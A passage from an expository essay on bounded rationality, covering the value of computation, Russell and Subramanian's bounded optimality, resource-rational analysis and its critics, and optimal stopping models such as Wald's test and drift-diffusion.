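The fraction also depends on where we put the zero of utility, which is arbitrary in expected utility theory. Camara assigns zero to winning nothing. If we added 100 to every utility, even the bracketing agent at the wheel would get over 99% of the best payoff. This is less of a problem for the agent that runs both rules, since it does at least as well as the bracketing agent wherever we put the zero.

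The form of the menus matters too, because an agent could check every combination if the menu listed them all. Even product menus are easy if all payoffs are certain and more is always better, because the agent can take the highest payoff in each part. The hard menus in the proofs have payoffs that are correlated across parts. But Camara doesn't make menus hard by describing them obscurely, for example by offering shares in a trucking firm whose profits depend on whether a short enough delivery route exists.

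The theorems also assume different conjectures. Theorem 1 needs only P ≠ NP, which 88% of the theoretical computer scientists in a 2018 poll believed. The other two allow for agents that have adapted in advance to menus of a certain size, so they need stronger assumptions. The trilemma assumes that NP-hard problems remain intractable even for a machine that gets a hint based on the length of the input. Theorem 2 assumes that, even with such hints, solving a standard NP-hard problem takes exponential time. Camara doesn't know whether the stronger assumptions are necessary.

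Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010), in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that computational limits have no empirical consequences for consumer theory. They proved that if any utility function fits a record of a consumer's purchases within a budget, so does one that is easy to maximise.

Both results can be true. A finite record of purchases is consistent with many utility functions, so Echenique, Golovin and Wierman can pick one that is easy to maximise. Camara's agent has a choice for every pair of lotteries, which leaves no such freedom. A shopper's receipts therefore can't show that she is solving an intractable problem, but they also don't guarantee that the easy utility function will fit what she buys next.

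Echenique (2014) proved in *Testing for separability is hard* that it is also hard to test, using purchase records, whether people's preferences divide into separate parts. Experimenters can test for bracketing more directly. Ellis and Freeman divided decisions into parts, paid people according to the total, and varied which other parts appeared alongside a given part. If someone brackets narrowly, her choices within the parts should fit a single set of preferences, whatever else is on offer, whereas if she considers everything together, it is her totals that should fit one. The participants invested in risky assets, divided money between people, and shopped for fictitious goods whose payoffs the experimenters had set.

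In the published version of *Revealing choice bracketing* (2024), 40–43% of participants were consistent with narrow bracketing, depending on the experiment, and 0–16% with considering everything together. After adjusting for how precise each model's predictions were, Ellis and Freeman found that narrow bracketing best described 74% of participants. This supports Camara's prediction about behaviour but not the proposed cause, because the problems were small enough for a computer to solve easily. Ellis and Freeman suggest that people may not know how to consider the parts together, may not realise how much they could gain by doing so, or may want an easier decision.

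## What is the right standard when computation has a cost?

Camara proposes defining rationality as approximately maximising what one cares about, but a good approximation can still take too much time and effort to find. Someone who spends a week finding a restaurant within 1% of the best has probably done worse than someone who found one 90% as good in a minute. A standard for agents with limited time has to account for the time and effort they spend choosing.

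### From acts to procedures

Herbert Simon called a choice *procedurally rational* if it resulted from appropriate deliberation, whether or not it was the best choice. His best-known procedure is *satisficing*, which means taking the first option that meets a preset standard, the *aspiration level*. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. The second gamble's payoffs all lie between $5.50 and $9.75, so she takes it without looking at the remaining five.

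One of the gambles she ignored may have a higher expected utility, so the case for satisficing rests on the time it saves. How well it works depends on her aspiration level. If the level is too low, she stops at a poor gamble. She may also search all seven without finding one that meets her level, if she sets it too high. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian pointed out that one can calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but that this calculation doesn't allow for changes in the agent's design. It finds the best satisficer, and some other kind of procedure might do better.

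The statistician I. J. Good proposed a more general standard in 1971. He called ordinary expected utility maximisation type I rationality, and used *type II rationality* for maximising expected utility while taking into account the time and effort that deliberation takes. A type II rational chess player thinks about a move only for as long as the thinking is worth the time on her clock.

### What is a computation worth?

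To apply Good's standard, we need to know how much a computation is worth. Suppose option A pays 5 for certain and option B pays either 6 or 2. The agent could work out which, but hasn't yet, and treats the two as equally likely. B's expected utility is 4, so if the agent has to choose now, it takes A and gets 5. If it does the computation first, it takes B when B turns out to pay 6 and takes A otherwise, which gives it

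0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5

on average. The computation improves its choice by 0.5, so the agent should run it only if it costs less than that.

The *value of computation* is how much one more computation is expected to improve the eventual choice, minus the cost of that computation. If the expected improvement is 0.5 and the cost is 0.2, the value is 0.3. The traveller at the junction thought each turn was worth 5 and could find the one worth 10 at a cost of 1, so the value was 4.

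A computation that couldn't change the agent's choice has no benefit, however much it would reduce the agent's uncertainty. If B were worth either 4.9 or 3.1, A would be better in both cases, so working out B's value would be a waste of effort.

The word "eventual" matters because some computations are useful only in combination. Suppose B has utility 7 if two separate sums both come out favourably and 2 otherwise, and each sum is equally likely to come out either way. If the first is favourable, B's expected utility rises from 3.25 to 4.5, which is still less than 5. An agent that values each sum as if it had to choose immediately afterwards will therefore do neither. But if it does the first sum, and does the second only when the first is favourable, its expected utility is 5.5 before costs. It does one and a half sums on average, so the plan is worthwhile if each sum costs less than a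 third of a unit of utility.

The cost is often a lost opportunity. If the agent could earn 0.2 a minute by moving on to its next choice, a computation that takes one minute costs 0.2, and one that takes three minutes costs 0.6.

*Metareasoning*, or reasoning about one's own reasoning, is one way to put this into practice. In the late 1980s Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general method for a program to estimate how an individual computation would affect what it did. The method did part of the work in advance so that the program could make these estimates quickly while running. Russell and Subramanian consider such techniques useful but see no reason to think they are optimal.

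### Deciding how to decide

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. In the example with A and B, the agent must calculate two expected utilities, 4 and 5.5, to decide whether to look into B, but only the first to choose without looking. In a game like chess, there are far more ways to search for a move than moves, so choosing the best way to search may be harder than choosing a move.

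This threatens an infinite regress. If the agent should compute only when computing is worth the cost, then it should estimate the value of a computation only when the estimate is worth its cost, and so on. A real agent can't complete infinitely many steps, so it has to stop at some level without having worked out whether it should. This is true even if the total cost would be less than the 0.5 that the agent stands to gain. For example, if the original computation costs 0.3 and each further level costs a tenth of the one below, the total is only a third of a unit. Nothing guarantees that the costs will shrink in this way.

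The economist Barton Lipman formalised the regress in *How to Decide How to Decide How to…* (1991). He showed that the hierarchy of problems can have a fixed point, a problem that already includes the question of how to solve it, so moving up another level changes nothing. Economists can therefore describe an agent as choosing optimally given its limits without contradicting themselves. But an agent that had to find the fixed point itself would still need a procedure and time to do so.

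Russell and Subramanian raise another difficulty with applying type II rationality to one decision at a time. Suppose that B in fact yields 6. The agent then does best to take B at once, without deliberating, and get the full 6. Similarly, the best way to search for a chess move within a time limit is to examine whichever lines happen to lead to the best move. An agent could reliably do these things only if it already knew the answer. Russell and Subramanian accept that Good and Simon may instead have meant finding a design that keeps deliberation costs down in general, and they argue that we should evaluate designs.

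### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian call their own standard *bounded optimality*, a term that Eric Horvitz had introduced to artificial intelligence in 1987. They divide an agent into a machine, *M*, and a program, *l*, which the machine runs. Write *p*(*e*) for the probability that the agent finds itself in environment *e*, and U(*l*, *M*, *e*) for the utility of everything that happens there when *M* runs *l*. The expected utility of the program across the whole set of environments, **E**, is

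V(*l*, *M*, **E**) = Σ *p*(*e*) × U(*l*, *M*, *e*).

A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

*l*\* = argmax V(*l*, *M*, **E**),

where *l* ranges over all the programs that *M* can run. In other words, no other program would give this machine a higher expected utility in these environments.

The formula doesn't need a separate term to penalise delay. The machine can carry out only so many instructions in each moment, and the world keeps changing while it runs, so a slow program is judged by the results of acting late. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose a tournament game on time. Russell and Subramanian call such a program *calculatively rational*, because it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started.

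The advantage of bounded optimality is that some program always achieves it. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 67,108,864 bits, so it can hold 2 to the power of 67,108,864 different programs. Only a tiny fraction of these play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected results in tournaments. We may not know which one it is, and Russell and Subramanian agree with Dennett that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. Dennett's example was a philosophy department's procedure for admitting PhD students.

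Bounded optimality still means maximising expected utility, but over programs rather than acts. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between A, which always yields 5, and B, which yields 6 half the time and 2 the rest of the time. If finding out what B will yield reduces utility by 0.3, the program that finds out and then chooses has an expected utility of 5.2, compared with 5 for always taking A and 4 for always taking B. If finding out reduces utility by 0.6, that program's expected utility is only 4.9, and always taking A is the best of the three. An agent that always takes A calculates nothing and misses out on 1 unit of utility whenever B would have yielded 6, but it is bounded-optimal if no other program its machine can run does better.

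Evaluating programs also avoids the problem that the laws of probability require an agent to know the results of its calculations in advance. In the formula for bounded optimality, the probabilities describe how often the agent will face each problem, not what the agent believes about arithmetic. A designer who knows the factors of every number can still ask which program would do best on a slow machine.

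### Sorting the post

Russell and Subramanian illustrate their theory with a machine that reads the postal code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. When the next letter arrives, the machine has to act on its best reading so far. In a simplified version, suppose the machine can run two neural networks. The quick one takes 1 second and is right 60% of the time. The slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 90% of the time. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1, and any other is worth 0.

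| Program | Next letter arrives after exactly 5 seconds | Next letter arrives at a random time within 10 seconds | No deadline, but each second costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick network | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Slow network | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

A different program is best in each environment. If letters arrive at random times, running both networks is best because the machine has a rough reading after 1 second, with utility 0.6, and a better one after 6 seconds, with utility 0.9. The next letter arrives between those times with probability 0.5 and later with probability 0.4, so the program's expected utility is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. Russell and Subramanian prove that a single procedure is enough when the deadline is known or each second reduces utility by a fixed amount, but that a sequence of procedures can be necessary when the deadline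 is uncertain. They also give algorithms for finding the best sequence.

In the simulation, the machine had 40 networks, which took between 1 and 40 seconds. Accuracy rose with time, from 59% after 1 second to 83% after 2. The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence achieved about 7% more utility on the same hardware. When arrival times became more variable, the sequence still performed well and its lead grew.

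The proof of optimality covers only programs that run the given networks one after another. Someone might build a better sorter by letting the slow network reuse the quick one's work, a possibility Russell and Subramanian leave for future research.

Strict bounded optimality is also fragile, since a slightly faster chip or a change in the flow of letters can make a different program best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program *l* has it if there is some fixed number *k* such that, in all sufficiently complex environments,

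V\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ V\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*)

for every rival program *l*′. Here *n* measures how complex the environment is, V\* is the program's worst result in environments of that complexity, and *kM* is the same machine made *k* times faster. So the program may need a better machine to match its rivals, but the extra speed it needs doesn't keep growing as its environment becomes more complex. Complexity theory ignores constant factors in running time for similar reasons.

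Under this weaker standard, a single program can handle any deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. For the simplified sorter, it runs the quick network three times and then the slow one, which finishes after 8 seconds, or after 2 seconds on a machine four times as fast. On the faster machine, this program is at least as good as any program on the original machine, whenever the next letter arrives. Four times the speed is enough in general, because the first slot longer than a deadline of *t* seconds lasts at most 2*t* seconds, and all the earlier slots together are shorter than that slot.

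If there is no deadline and each second of delay lowers utility, the universal program has no way to determine when to stop. Someone has to give it an aspiration level, as in Simon's satisficing. And because a brain can't be made to run four times faster, asymptotic bounded optimality shows only that a program's general design is sound, not that it is the best program for the machine that has to run it.

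### Who finds the program?

Bounded optimality suggests a reply to the regress: the agent only has to run its program, because something else has already found it. The mail sorter's program was found by its designer. Lieder and Griffiths think that for most human decisions, evolution, learning and childhood development have already supplied simple rules that people can rely on, so they don't have to discover them on the spot.

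The reply succeeds as a defence of the standard. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program does better on the same machine, regardless of how it was found, just as an act can have the highest expected utility even if the agent chose it by reflex. But if the claim is that real agents come close to the standard, something must have searched for their programs, and Rich and colleagues proved that this search can itself be NP-hard. The designer also has to decide how long to search, so the regress recurs at the design stage.

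However, the designer has to search only once. If the search lowers utility by 1,000 and the better program raises the utility of each choice by 0.2, the gains make up for the search after 5,000 choices. The designer can also end up with a much better program without finding the best one or searching for exactly the right length of time.

Russell and Subramanian bound how far learned procedures can fall short of the optimum. Suppose training gives the sorter networks that are each within 0.02 of the best possible accuracy for their running time, and the estimates of their accuracy are wrong by at most 0.01. Then the sequence that looks best has an expected utility within 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 of the true optimum. For some kinds of procedure, the number of examples needed for such guarantees grows only polynomially.

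But the theorem assumes that the environment stays the same during learning, and that learning happens outside the agent and takes none of its machine's time. Russell and Subramanian point out that an agent that learns on its own machine may have no stable best program, and may have to keep rewriting itself as its program becomes obsolete.

Lieder and Griffiths say that evolution can be expected to produce near-optimal procedures only where selection was strong for long enough, and that learning requires enough relevant experience. Neither will single out the best procedure if many others do almost as well. And since the processes that adapt our minds are limited, people may have to use heuristics to choose their heuristics. So the reply is most convincing for choices that are common and important, such as finding one's way home. It is less convincing for choosing a pension, because most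 people do this once or twice and learn the result decades later.

### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists have turned bounded optimality into a method for discovering how people think. Griffiths, Lieder and Noah Goodman proposed it in 2015 as a level of analysis between the computational and the algorithmic. It extends Anderson's rational analysis by taking computational limits into account.

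A researcher using *resource-rational analysis* starts with a computational-level description of a problem and its solution. She then makes assumptions about which basic operations the mind can perform and how much each one costs. Next, she works out which procedure makes the best use of them. If *h* stands for a procedure, the best one is

*h*\* = argmax [E(utility of the result) − E(cost of running *h*)],

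where E stands for the average over the situations in which someone might use *h*, and *h* ranges over the procedures a brain could carry out. Finally, she compares the predictions with people's behaviour and, if they don't match, revises her assumptions and starts again.

The cost term represents a decision's effect on the rest of the person's life. Lieder and Griffiths begin with a formula for the best mind over a whole lifetime, which, like Russell and Subramanian's, has no separate cost term. Applying this formula directly would be hopeless, so they divide life into episodes and subtract a cost from each decision's value for the time and attention it takes away from later ones.

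Resource-rational analysis is meant to explain why a system uses one procedure rather than another, by showing that the procedure is the best available given certain operations and costs. This question lies between Marr's levels. The rules of fair billing explain why a cash register adds, but not why it uses a particular procedure, since any procedure for adding satisfies them. Similarly, for the agent that imagines extreme outcomes more often than they occur, expected utility theory determines which outcomes it should imagine only when the agent is limited to a few draws.

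### Can costs be chosen to fit anything?

If researchers can revise the costs whenever a prediction fails, they may be able to make any behaviour look optimal. In the earlier version of the choice, B pays 6 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, and taking it loses 1.4 on average. Suppose a psychologist assumes that people choose by imagining a few states, and that each of these draws has a cost. At a cost of 0.15 per draw, three draws give the lowest total of computation cost and expected loss. At 0.06, five draws do. The psychologist can therefore describe a participant as optimal whether she seems to make three draws or five, by choosing the cost to fit.

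The psychologist can also choose which procedures to compare. If he included always taking A without imagining anything, it would beat sampling whatever the cost of sampling. And if he assigned no cost to whatever procedure a person uses and an enormous cost to all the others, everyone would be resource-rational, which is as empty a result as the construction that made every agent an expected utility maximiser.

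Several commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's article make such objections. The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus argue that the theory, taken to its limit, becomes meaningless, because the brain's structure constrains everything it does. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev says that claims about human rationality require models whose costs researchers have fixed in advance, and that very few papers test such models. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that researchers assume a different constraint for each part of psychology, and would instead use only a limit on how much information the mind can carry.

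Lieder and Griffiths reject a single constraint because some limits concern how much computing people can do with information, not how much they can store or transmit. But they agree that researchers should ideally measure costs independently, for example by testing processing speed or working memory. If researchers have to estimate costs from behaviour, they should judge the model by whether it predicts other behaviour it wasn't designed to fit. If the payoffs in the choice between A and B become ten times larger and the cost of each draw stays at 0.15, the best number of draws rises from three to six. A participant who still makes three draws is evidence against the psychologist's model, and if the psychologist changes the assumed cost to fit this result, the model no longer explains the first one.

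Davis and Marcus also note that most people can remember decisions in which impatience led to large losses they could have foreseen. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people can't work out exactly how long to think about each decision, because that would be even harder than making the decision. A resource-rational person will therefore sometimes be too hasty and sometimes think for too long. This reply can explain isolated examples, but not why someone with plenty of practice would nearly always be too hasty in decisions that matter.

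Lieder and Griffiths add that they were never trying to prove that people are rational. They assume optimality to generate hypotheses about how the mind works, and they accept Rahnev's point that a successful prediction shows only that the assumption is useful. This is a good defence of the method, but it limits what they can claim. They also suggest that many supposed biases may be the best use of limited resources, and a model that merely fits the data can't establish this. As they acknowledge, we can treat a resource-rational procedure as a standard for how people should think only once we have independent evidence of the limits.

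### Does the original norm survive?

Lieder and Griffiths say that resource rationality gets its authority from expected utility theory, in answer to a question from the philosopher Matteo Colombo. Their proposed definition of "cognitive bias" seems at first to discard the norm that an agent ought to choose the act with the highest expected utility, because it defines bias as a departure from resource rationality rather than from logic, probability theory or expected utility theory.

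One argument for replacing the norm is that "ought" often implies "can". If no program that a machine can run always picks the best act, there is little point in telling the agent that it ought to. Icard holds that a theory of rationality should stay close to what agents can do. Its verdicts then concern the best way for an agent to proceed, given its constraints and what it means for things to go well for it. David Thorstad's *Inquiry under Bounds* (2024) also follows Simon in shifting the focus from attitudes to procedures, and defends a broadly consequentialist theory of how agents with limited abilities should inquire.

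The original norm can also be a bad guide to design. Russell and Subramanian suspect that programs designed to reach the right answer eventually are poor starting points for programs that have to be fast. An engineer who had to pick one network for the mail sorter, and wanted it to be as accurate as possible, would pick the slow one. If letters arrived at random times, the slow network would sort 45% of them correctly, while the quick one would sort 54%.

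But we still need the original norm as an ideal for some purposes. Suppose again that B pays 6 or 2 with equal probability and that it costs 0.6 to find out which. The best program always takes A and gets 5. If finding out were free, the agent could get 5.5 on average, so a faster machine could be worth up to 0.5 per choice. Bounded optimality takes the machine as given, so we have to compare the best program with an unlimited agent to see how much the agent loses because of its limits. Lieder and Griffiths themselves ask whether evolution should have equipped us with better brains, and we can't answer that question with a standard that takes our present brains for granted.

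So expected utility remains a good way to rank acts, even if we stop requiring limited agents always to take the highest-ranked one. Instead, we require the designer to choose the highest-ranked program. A designer who ranks programs by expected utility satisfies the axioms, but the chosen program may violate them, as Camara's greedy agent does.

Colombo doubts that the usual arguments for maximising expected utility carry over to resource rationality. He seems to be right about the arguments from consistency, at least for individual choices, because the best program may choose inconsistently. Lieder and Griffiths rely instead on the argument that, in the long run, a resource-rational mind gets the highest utility its owner is capable of. This applies to the average over many situations, so it doesn't show that a particular choice was good.

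Colombo also asks how far people may fall short of the standard before we call them irrational. Lieder and Griffiths don't give a threshold. They recommend judging people relative to their own goals, limits and environment, and saying exactly which kind of rationality is in question. Because these limits vary, the same strategy could be rational for one person and irrational for another. For example, a memory strategy designed for someone who can hold seven items in mind might be disastrous for someone who can hold only four.

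## How long should an agent deliberate before it acts?

If thinking has a cost, an agent has to stop at some point, and the best point depends on how fast its choices improve. Suppose an agent must choose between two options, one of which is right. It draws samples, each of which favours the right option with probability 0.7, and goes with the majority. With one sample, it is right 70% of the time. With three, it is right if at least two of them favour the right option, which has a probability of

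0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

Five samples raise this to 0.837 and seven to 0.874. If the agent breaks ties by tossing a coin, adding one sample to an odd number doesn't improve accuracy, so four samples are no better than three. This is an example of the *speed-accuracy trade-off*, in which taking longer to decide makes the decision more likely to be correct.

Now suppose the agent faces one such choice after another. It gets 1 for each correct choice and nothing for a wrong one, and each choice takes the time to draw the samples plus the time to act. The table shows the average number of correct choices it makes in the time needed to draw 10,000 samples.

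| Samples per choice | Accuracy | Correct choices if acting takes as long as 10 samples | Correct choices if acting takes as long as 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 0.500 | 500 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 636 | 69.3 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 603 | 76.1 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 558 | 79.7 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 514 | 81.7 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 439 | 83.0 |
| 15 | 0.950 | 380 | 82.6 |

If acting takes as long as drawing 10 samples, the agent should draw only one. Drawing three would make it correct 12% more often, but each choice would take 18% longer. If acting takes as long as drawing 100 samples, drawing three instead of one makes each choice only 2% longer, and the best number to draw is 11.

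### One and done

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, used this kind of reasoning to defend people who seem to think very little. In many experiments, a group's answers together match the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign, but each person's answers look like guesses based on one or two samples. Statisticians who use sampling often draw hundreds or thousands, so some psychologists concluded that such people aren't approximating the ideal at all. Vul and colleagues reply that a good choice takes only a few samples, not the many needed to estimate a probability accurately.

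Their samples differ from those in the table. The agent already has beliefs, according to which the better option is right with probability *p*, and it samples from these beliefs by imagining how things might be. However long it does this, it can only find out which option is more probable, so its accuracy can't exceed *p*. If *q* is the probability that most of its samples favour the better option, the agent is right with probability

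*q* × *p* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.7, the agent is right 58% of the time with one sample, 61% with three, and 70% with unlimited samples. It gains less from extra samples here, so it should take fewer. If acting takes as long as drawing 100 samples, the best number falls from eleven to seven.

The agent doesn't know *p* before it starts, so Vul and colleagues treat every value as equally likely. On that assumption, an agent that draws an odd number of samples, *k*, is right with an average probability of

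(3*k* + 5) / (4(*k* + 2)).

The average probability of a correct choice is 0.667 with one sample and 0.7 with three, and it never exceeds 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, so the first sample provides two-thirds of the possible gain from deliberating.

If the only penalty for a wrong answer is the time it took, the agent should guess unless acting takes at least three times as long as drawing a sample. (Vul and colleagues say twice as long, but at that ratio, in the time one sample takes, guessing yields an average of 0.25 correct choices and drawing one sample before each choice yields 0.22.) Above that threshold, one sample is best until acting takes 39 times as long as sampling. If a wrong answer loses as much as a correct one gains, guessing gains nothing on average, and one sample is best until acting takes about ten times as long as sampling. Vul and colleagues think a ratio of ten is realistic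 for laboratory tasks, since a trial takes a few seconds and considering a hypothesis may take a few hundred milliseconds, though they admit this is speculation.

The best number of samples rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of options. For choices along a continuum, such as where to aim, the best number depends on how hard the task is. Vul and colleagues compare this to throwing a ball of paper into a bin. Careful aim is worth the time only at intermediate distances, such as across a room, because you can't miss a bin just below your hand and aiming won't help from the top of the Empire State Building.

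The argument for drawing one sample is weaker when some errors are far worse than others. In Russian roulette, an agent that imagines only one outcome will fail to imagine the bullet five times in six. Vul and colleagues suggest that an agent could sample high-stakes situations more often than their probability warrants, as the agent described earlier does with extreme outcomes.

Vul and colleagues also assume that each sample is exact and independent of the others. As we saw with the lamp and the map, even one sample of this kind can be extremely hard to get. They accept that producing a sample may take a lot of calculation. This strengthens their case for drawing few samples, but an agent that draws only one might still have to think for a long time.

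### Wald's test

An agent that always draws eleven samples wastes some of them, because the majority is settled once six agree. If the agent stops at that point, it draws 8.3 samples on average and is right just as often, though a different stopping rule is better still.

During the Second World War, the statisticians George Barnard and Abraham Wald independently developed a rule for when to stop sampling and choose between two options. Wald called it the *sequential probability ratio test*. After each sample, the agent calculates how probable all its samples so far would be if the first option were right, and divides this by how probable they would be if the second were right. It keeps sampling while this ratio stays between two limits, chooses the first option if the ratio rises above the upper limit, and chooses the second if it falls below the lower one (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues,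 2006, *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*).

In our example, each sample in favour of the first option multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.3, and each sample in favour of the second divides it by the same amount. The ratio therefore depends only on how far one option is ahead, and the test amounts to stopping when the lead reaches some number *T*. (The woman with three moods used this rule with *T* = 3.) If each sample favours the right option with probability *p*, the agent's accuracy is

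*a* = *p*ᵀ / (*p*ᵀ + (1 − *p*)ᵀ),

and the average number of samples is

*T* × (2*a* − 1) / (2*p* − 1).

With *p* = 0.7 and *T* = 3, the agent is right 92.7% of the time and draws an average of 6.4 samples. This is slightly more accurate than taking the majority of eleven samples, and it uses a little over half as many. The agent saves time because it stops early when the samples agree and continues when they conflict.

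Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer samples on average. The theorem doesn't specify how many errors to accept, so to set *T*, the agent also needs to know what time is worth. If acting takes as long as drawing 100 samples, the best lead is four. With that lead, the agent makes 88.5 correct choices in the time it would take to make 83.0 using the best fixed number of samples. If acting takes as long as drawing 10 samples, the best lead is one, which again means drawing a single sample.

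The theorem also assumes the agent knows how informative its samples are, as it does when *p* is 0.7 whichever option is right. Vul and colleagues compared three rules for an agent that doesn't know *p*: drawing a fixed number of samples, stopping when one option leads by a fixed number of samples, and stopping when one option has a fixed number of samples in its favour. Each rule was best for some sampling costs and payoffs. All three drew a similar number of samples on average, and very few when sampling was costly, so their main conclusion doesn't depend on the rule.

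### The drift-diffusion model

Evidence often arrives as a continuous stream. For example, someone might watch flickering dots on a screen and judge whether more are moving left or right. If we make Wald's samples more frequent and each one less informative, the lead becomes a quantity that drifts towards the correct answer while fluctuating at random. This is the *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists use to describe fast choices between two options.

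Let *x* be the net evidence in favour of the right answer, starting at 0. Over a very short time d*t*, it changes by

d*x* = *A* d*t* + *c* d*W*,

where *A* is the drift, or the average amount of evidence gained per second, *c* is the strength of the noise, and d*W* is a random quantity with mean 0 and variance d*t*. The agent gives the right answer if *x* reaches a threshold *z* and the wrong answer if it first reaches −*z*. The error rate, ER, and the mean decision time, DT, are

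ER = 1 / (1 + e^(2*Az*/*c*²))

DT = (*z*/*A*) × tanh(*Az*/*c*²).

Here e is about 2.718, and tanh(*y*) is (e^(2*y*) − 1)/(e^(2*y*) + 1), which rises from 0 towards 1 as *y* increases from 0. If *A*, *c* and *z* are all 1, the error rate is 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, and the mean decision time is 0.76 seconds.

A higher threshold makes the agent slower and more accurate. To find the best one, Bogacz and colleagues consider the *reward rate*, which is the number of correct answers per second:

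RR = (1 − ER) / (DT + *D*).

*D* is the time per trial that the agent doesn't spend deciding, because it is taking in the stimulus, moving or waiting for the next trial. The threshold that maximises the reward rate satisfies the equation

e^(2*Az*/*c*²) − 1 = (2*A*²/*c*²) × (*D* − *z*/*A*).

If *A* and *c* are 1 and *D* is 2 seconds, this becomes e^(2*z*) + 2*z* = 5, so the best threshold is about 0.65.

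| Threshold | Error rate | Mean decision time | Correct answers per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 0 seconds | 15.0 |
| 0.65 | 21% | 0.37 seconds | 19.9 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.76 seconds | 19.1 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 seconds | 15.0 |

An agent with a threshold of 2 is right 98% of the time, but it earns no more than one that guesses.

Experimenters sometimes make the agent wait longer after an error. To find the best threshold in that case, we add the whole extra wait to *D* in the equation. An agent should therefore deliberate just as long when it waits 2 seconds after every answer as when it waits half a second after a correct answer and 2 seconds after an error.

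The agent may also care about accuracy for its own sake, or lose some reward for each second it deliberates. The best threshold is different for each of these goals, but Bogacz and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of goals that combine speed and accuracy, no other decision process does better than the drift-diffusion model with the right threshold. An agent whose priorities change therefore only has to adjust its threshold.

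The best decision time is longest for problems of moderate difficulty. If the drift is zero, the evidence is worthless and the agent should guess at once. If the drift is very strong, the right answer is obvious almost immediately. When the agent uses the best threshold, its mean decision time is at most about a fifth of *D*, and it reaches this maximum on problems where it gets 18% of its answers wrong. Bogacz and colleagues derive the whole curve relating decision time to error rate. The curve doesn't depend on the drift, the noise or the threshold, so experimenters can compare it directly with people's performance.

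An agent may choose quickly because a problem is trivial or because it is hopeless. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (2024) makes a similar point, that response time alone may not reliably measure a problem's complexity.

### When the options may be nearly equal

The threshold in the drift-diffusion model stays constant because the agent is assumed to know the strength of the evidence but not which option it favours. That assumption is plausible in an experiment where every cloud of dots is equally clear. But someone choosing between two lunches usually doesn't know how much better one is than the other, and the difference may be too small to be worth thinking about.

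Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, work out when an agent should stop deliberating. In their model, the agent is uncertain about the utility of each option, receives a noisy signal about each, and loses a constant amount of utility for each second it deliberates. The signals can come from introspection and memory, as Strzalecki (2023) notes in *Sequential Evidence Accumulation*. For example, a diner might learn how much she would enjoy the soup by recalling the last time she had it.

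Suppose that, before thinking, the diner regards the two utilities as independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the noise in each signal has a variance of 1 per second. Let *Z* be the total signal so far for the soup minus the total for the salad. After *t* seconds, her estimate of the difference in utility is

*Z* / (1 + *t*).

If *Z* is 1 after one second, she estimates that the soup is better by 0.5, and she is 69% confident that it is better. If *Z* is 1 after nine seconds, she estimates a difference of only 0.1 and is 59% confident. She is less sure which is better, but she has learned that the difference is probably small. Another second of thought would improve her choice by 0.062 on average in the first case and by 0.018 in the second. If each second of thought loses her 0.06, she should keep thinking in the first case and choose the soup in the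 second.

By contrast, a diner who knew from the start that the utilities differed by exactly 1 would be 73% confident in both cases. If the signals were still balanced after a long time, she would attribute the balance to noise and have as much reason to continue as when she began.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the difference in estimated utility at which the agent should stop falls steadily towards zero. Later signals change its estimates less than early ones did, and a long period without a clear favourite suggests a near tie. When expressed in terms of *Z*, the stopping boundary also approaches zero, eventually in proportion to 1/*t*, but it may not fall steadily.

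The model implies that quick choices are more often correct than slow ones. The speed-accuracy trade-off still holds when an experimenter makes the agent wait longer, because the agent then has more information. But when the agent itself decides when to stop, it stops early because the signals happened to be strong, and strong signals are more common when one option is much better. Fudenberg and colleagues show that, averaged over problems that match the agent's prior beliefs, this selection effect always outweighs the benefit of extra information. With a constant threshold and a fixed drift, the two effects cancel out, so fast and slow choices are equally accurate.

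The result doesn't cover comparisons between different kinds of choice. People have more uncertain prior beliefs about houses than about lunches, so they should think longer about two houses than about two lunches, even if the difference in utility is the same. It also doesn't cover comparisons between people whose time is worth different amounts. Someone whose time is worth more will decide faster and less accurately.

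The assumption of a constant cost per second also matters. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if the cost can vary arbitrarily over time, optimal stopping is compatible with almost any pattern of choices and decision times. The costs in resource-rational analysis raise the same problem.

### Anytime algorithms

So far, thinking has meant collecting samples or signals, but an agent may instead be planning a route, packing a knapsack or searching for a chess move. Computer scientists have a more general concept for such computations, the *anytime algorithm*, a term Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced in the late 1980s. An agent can interrupt an anytime algorithm at any moment and still get an answer, usually a better one the longer the algorithm has run. The mail sorter that runs its quick network and then its slow one is a simple example.

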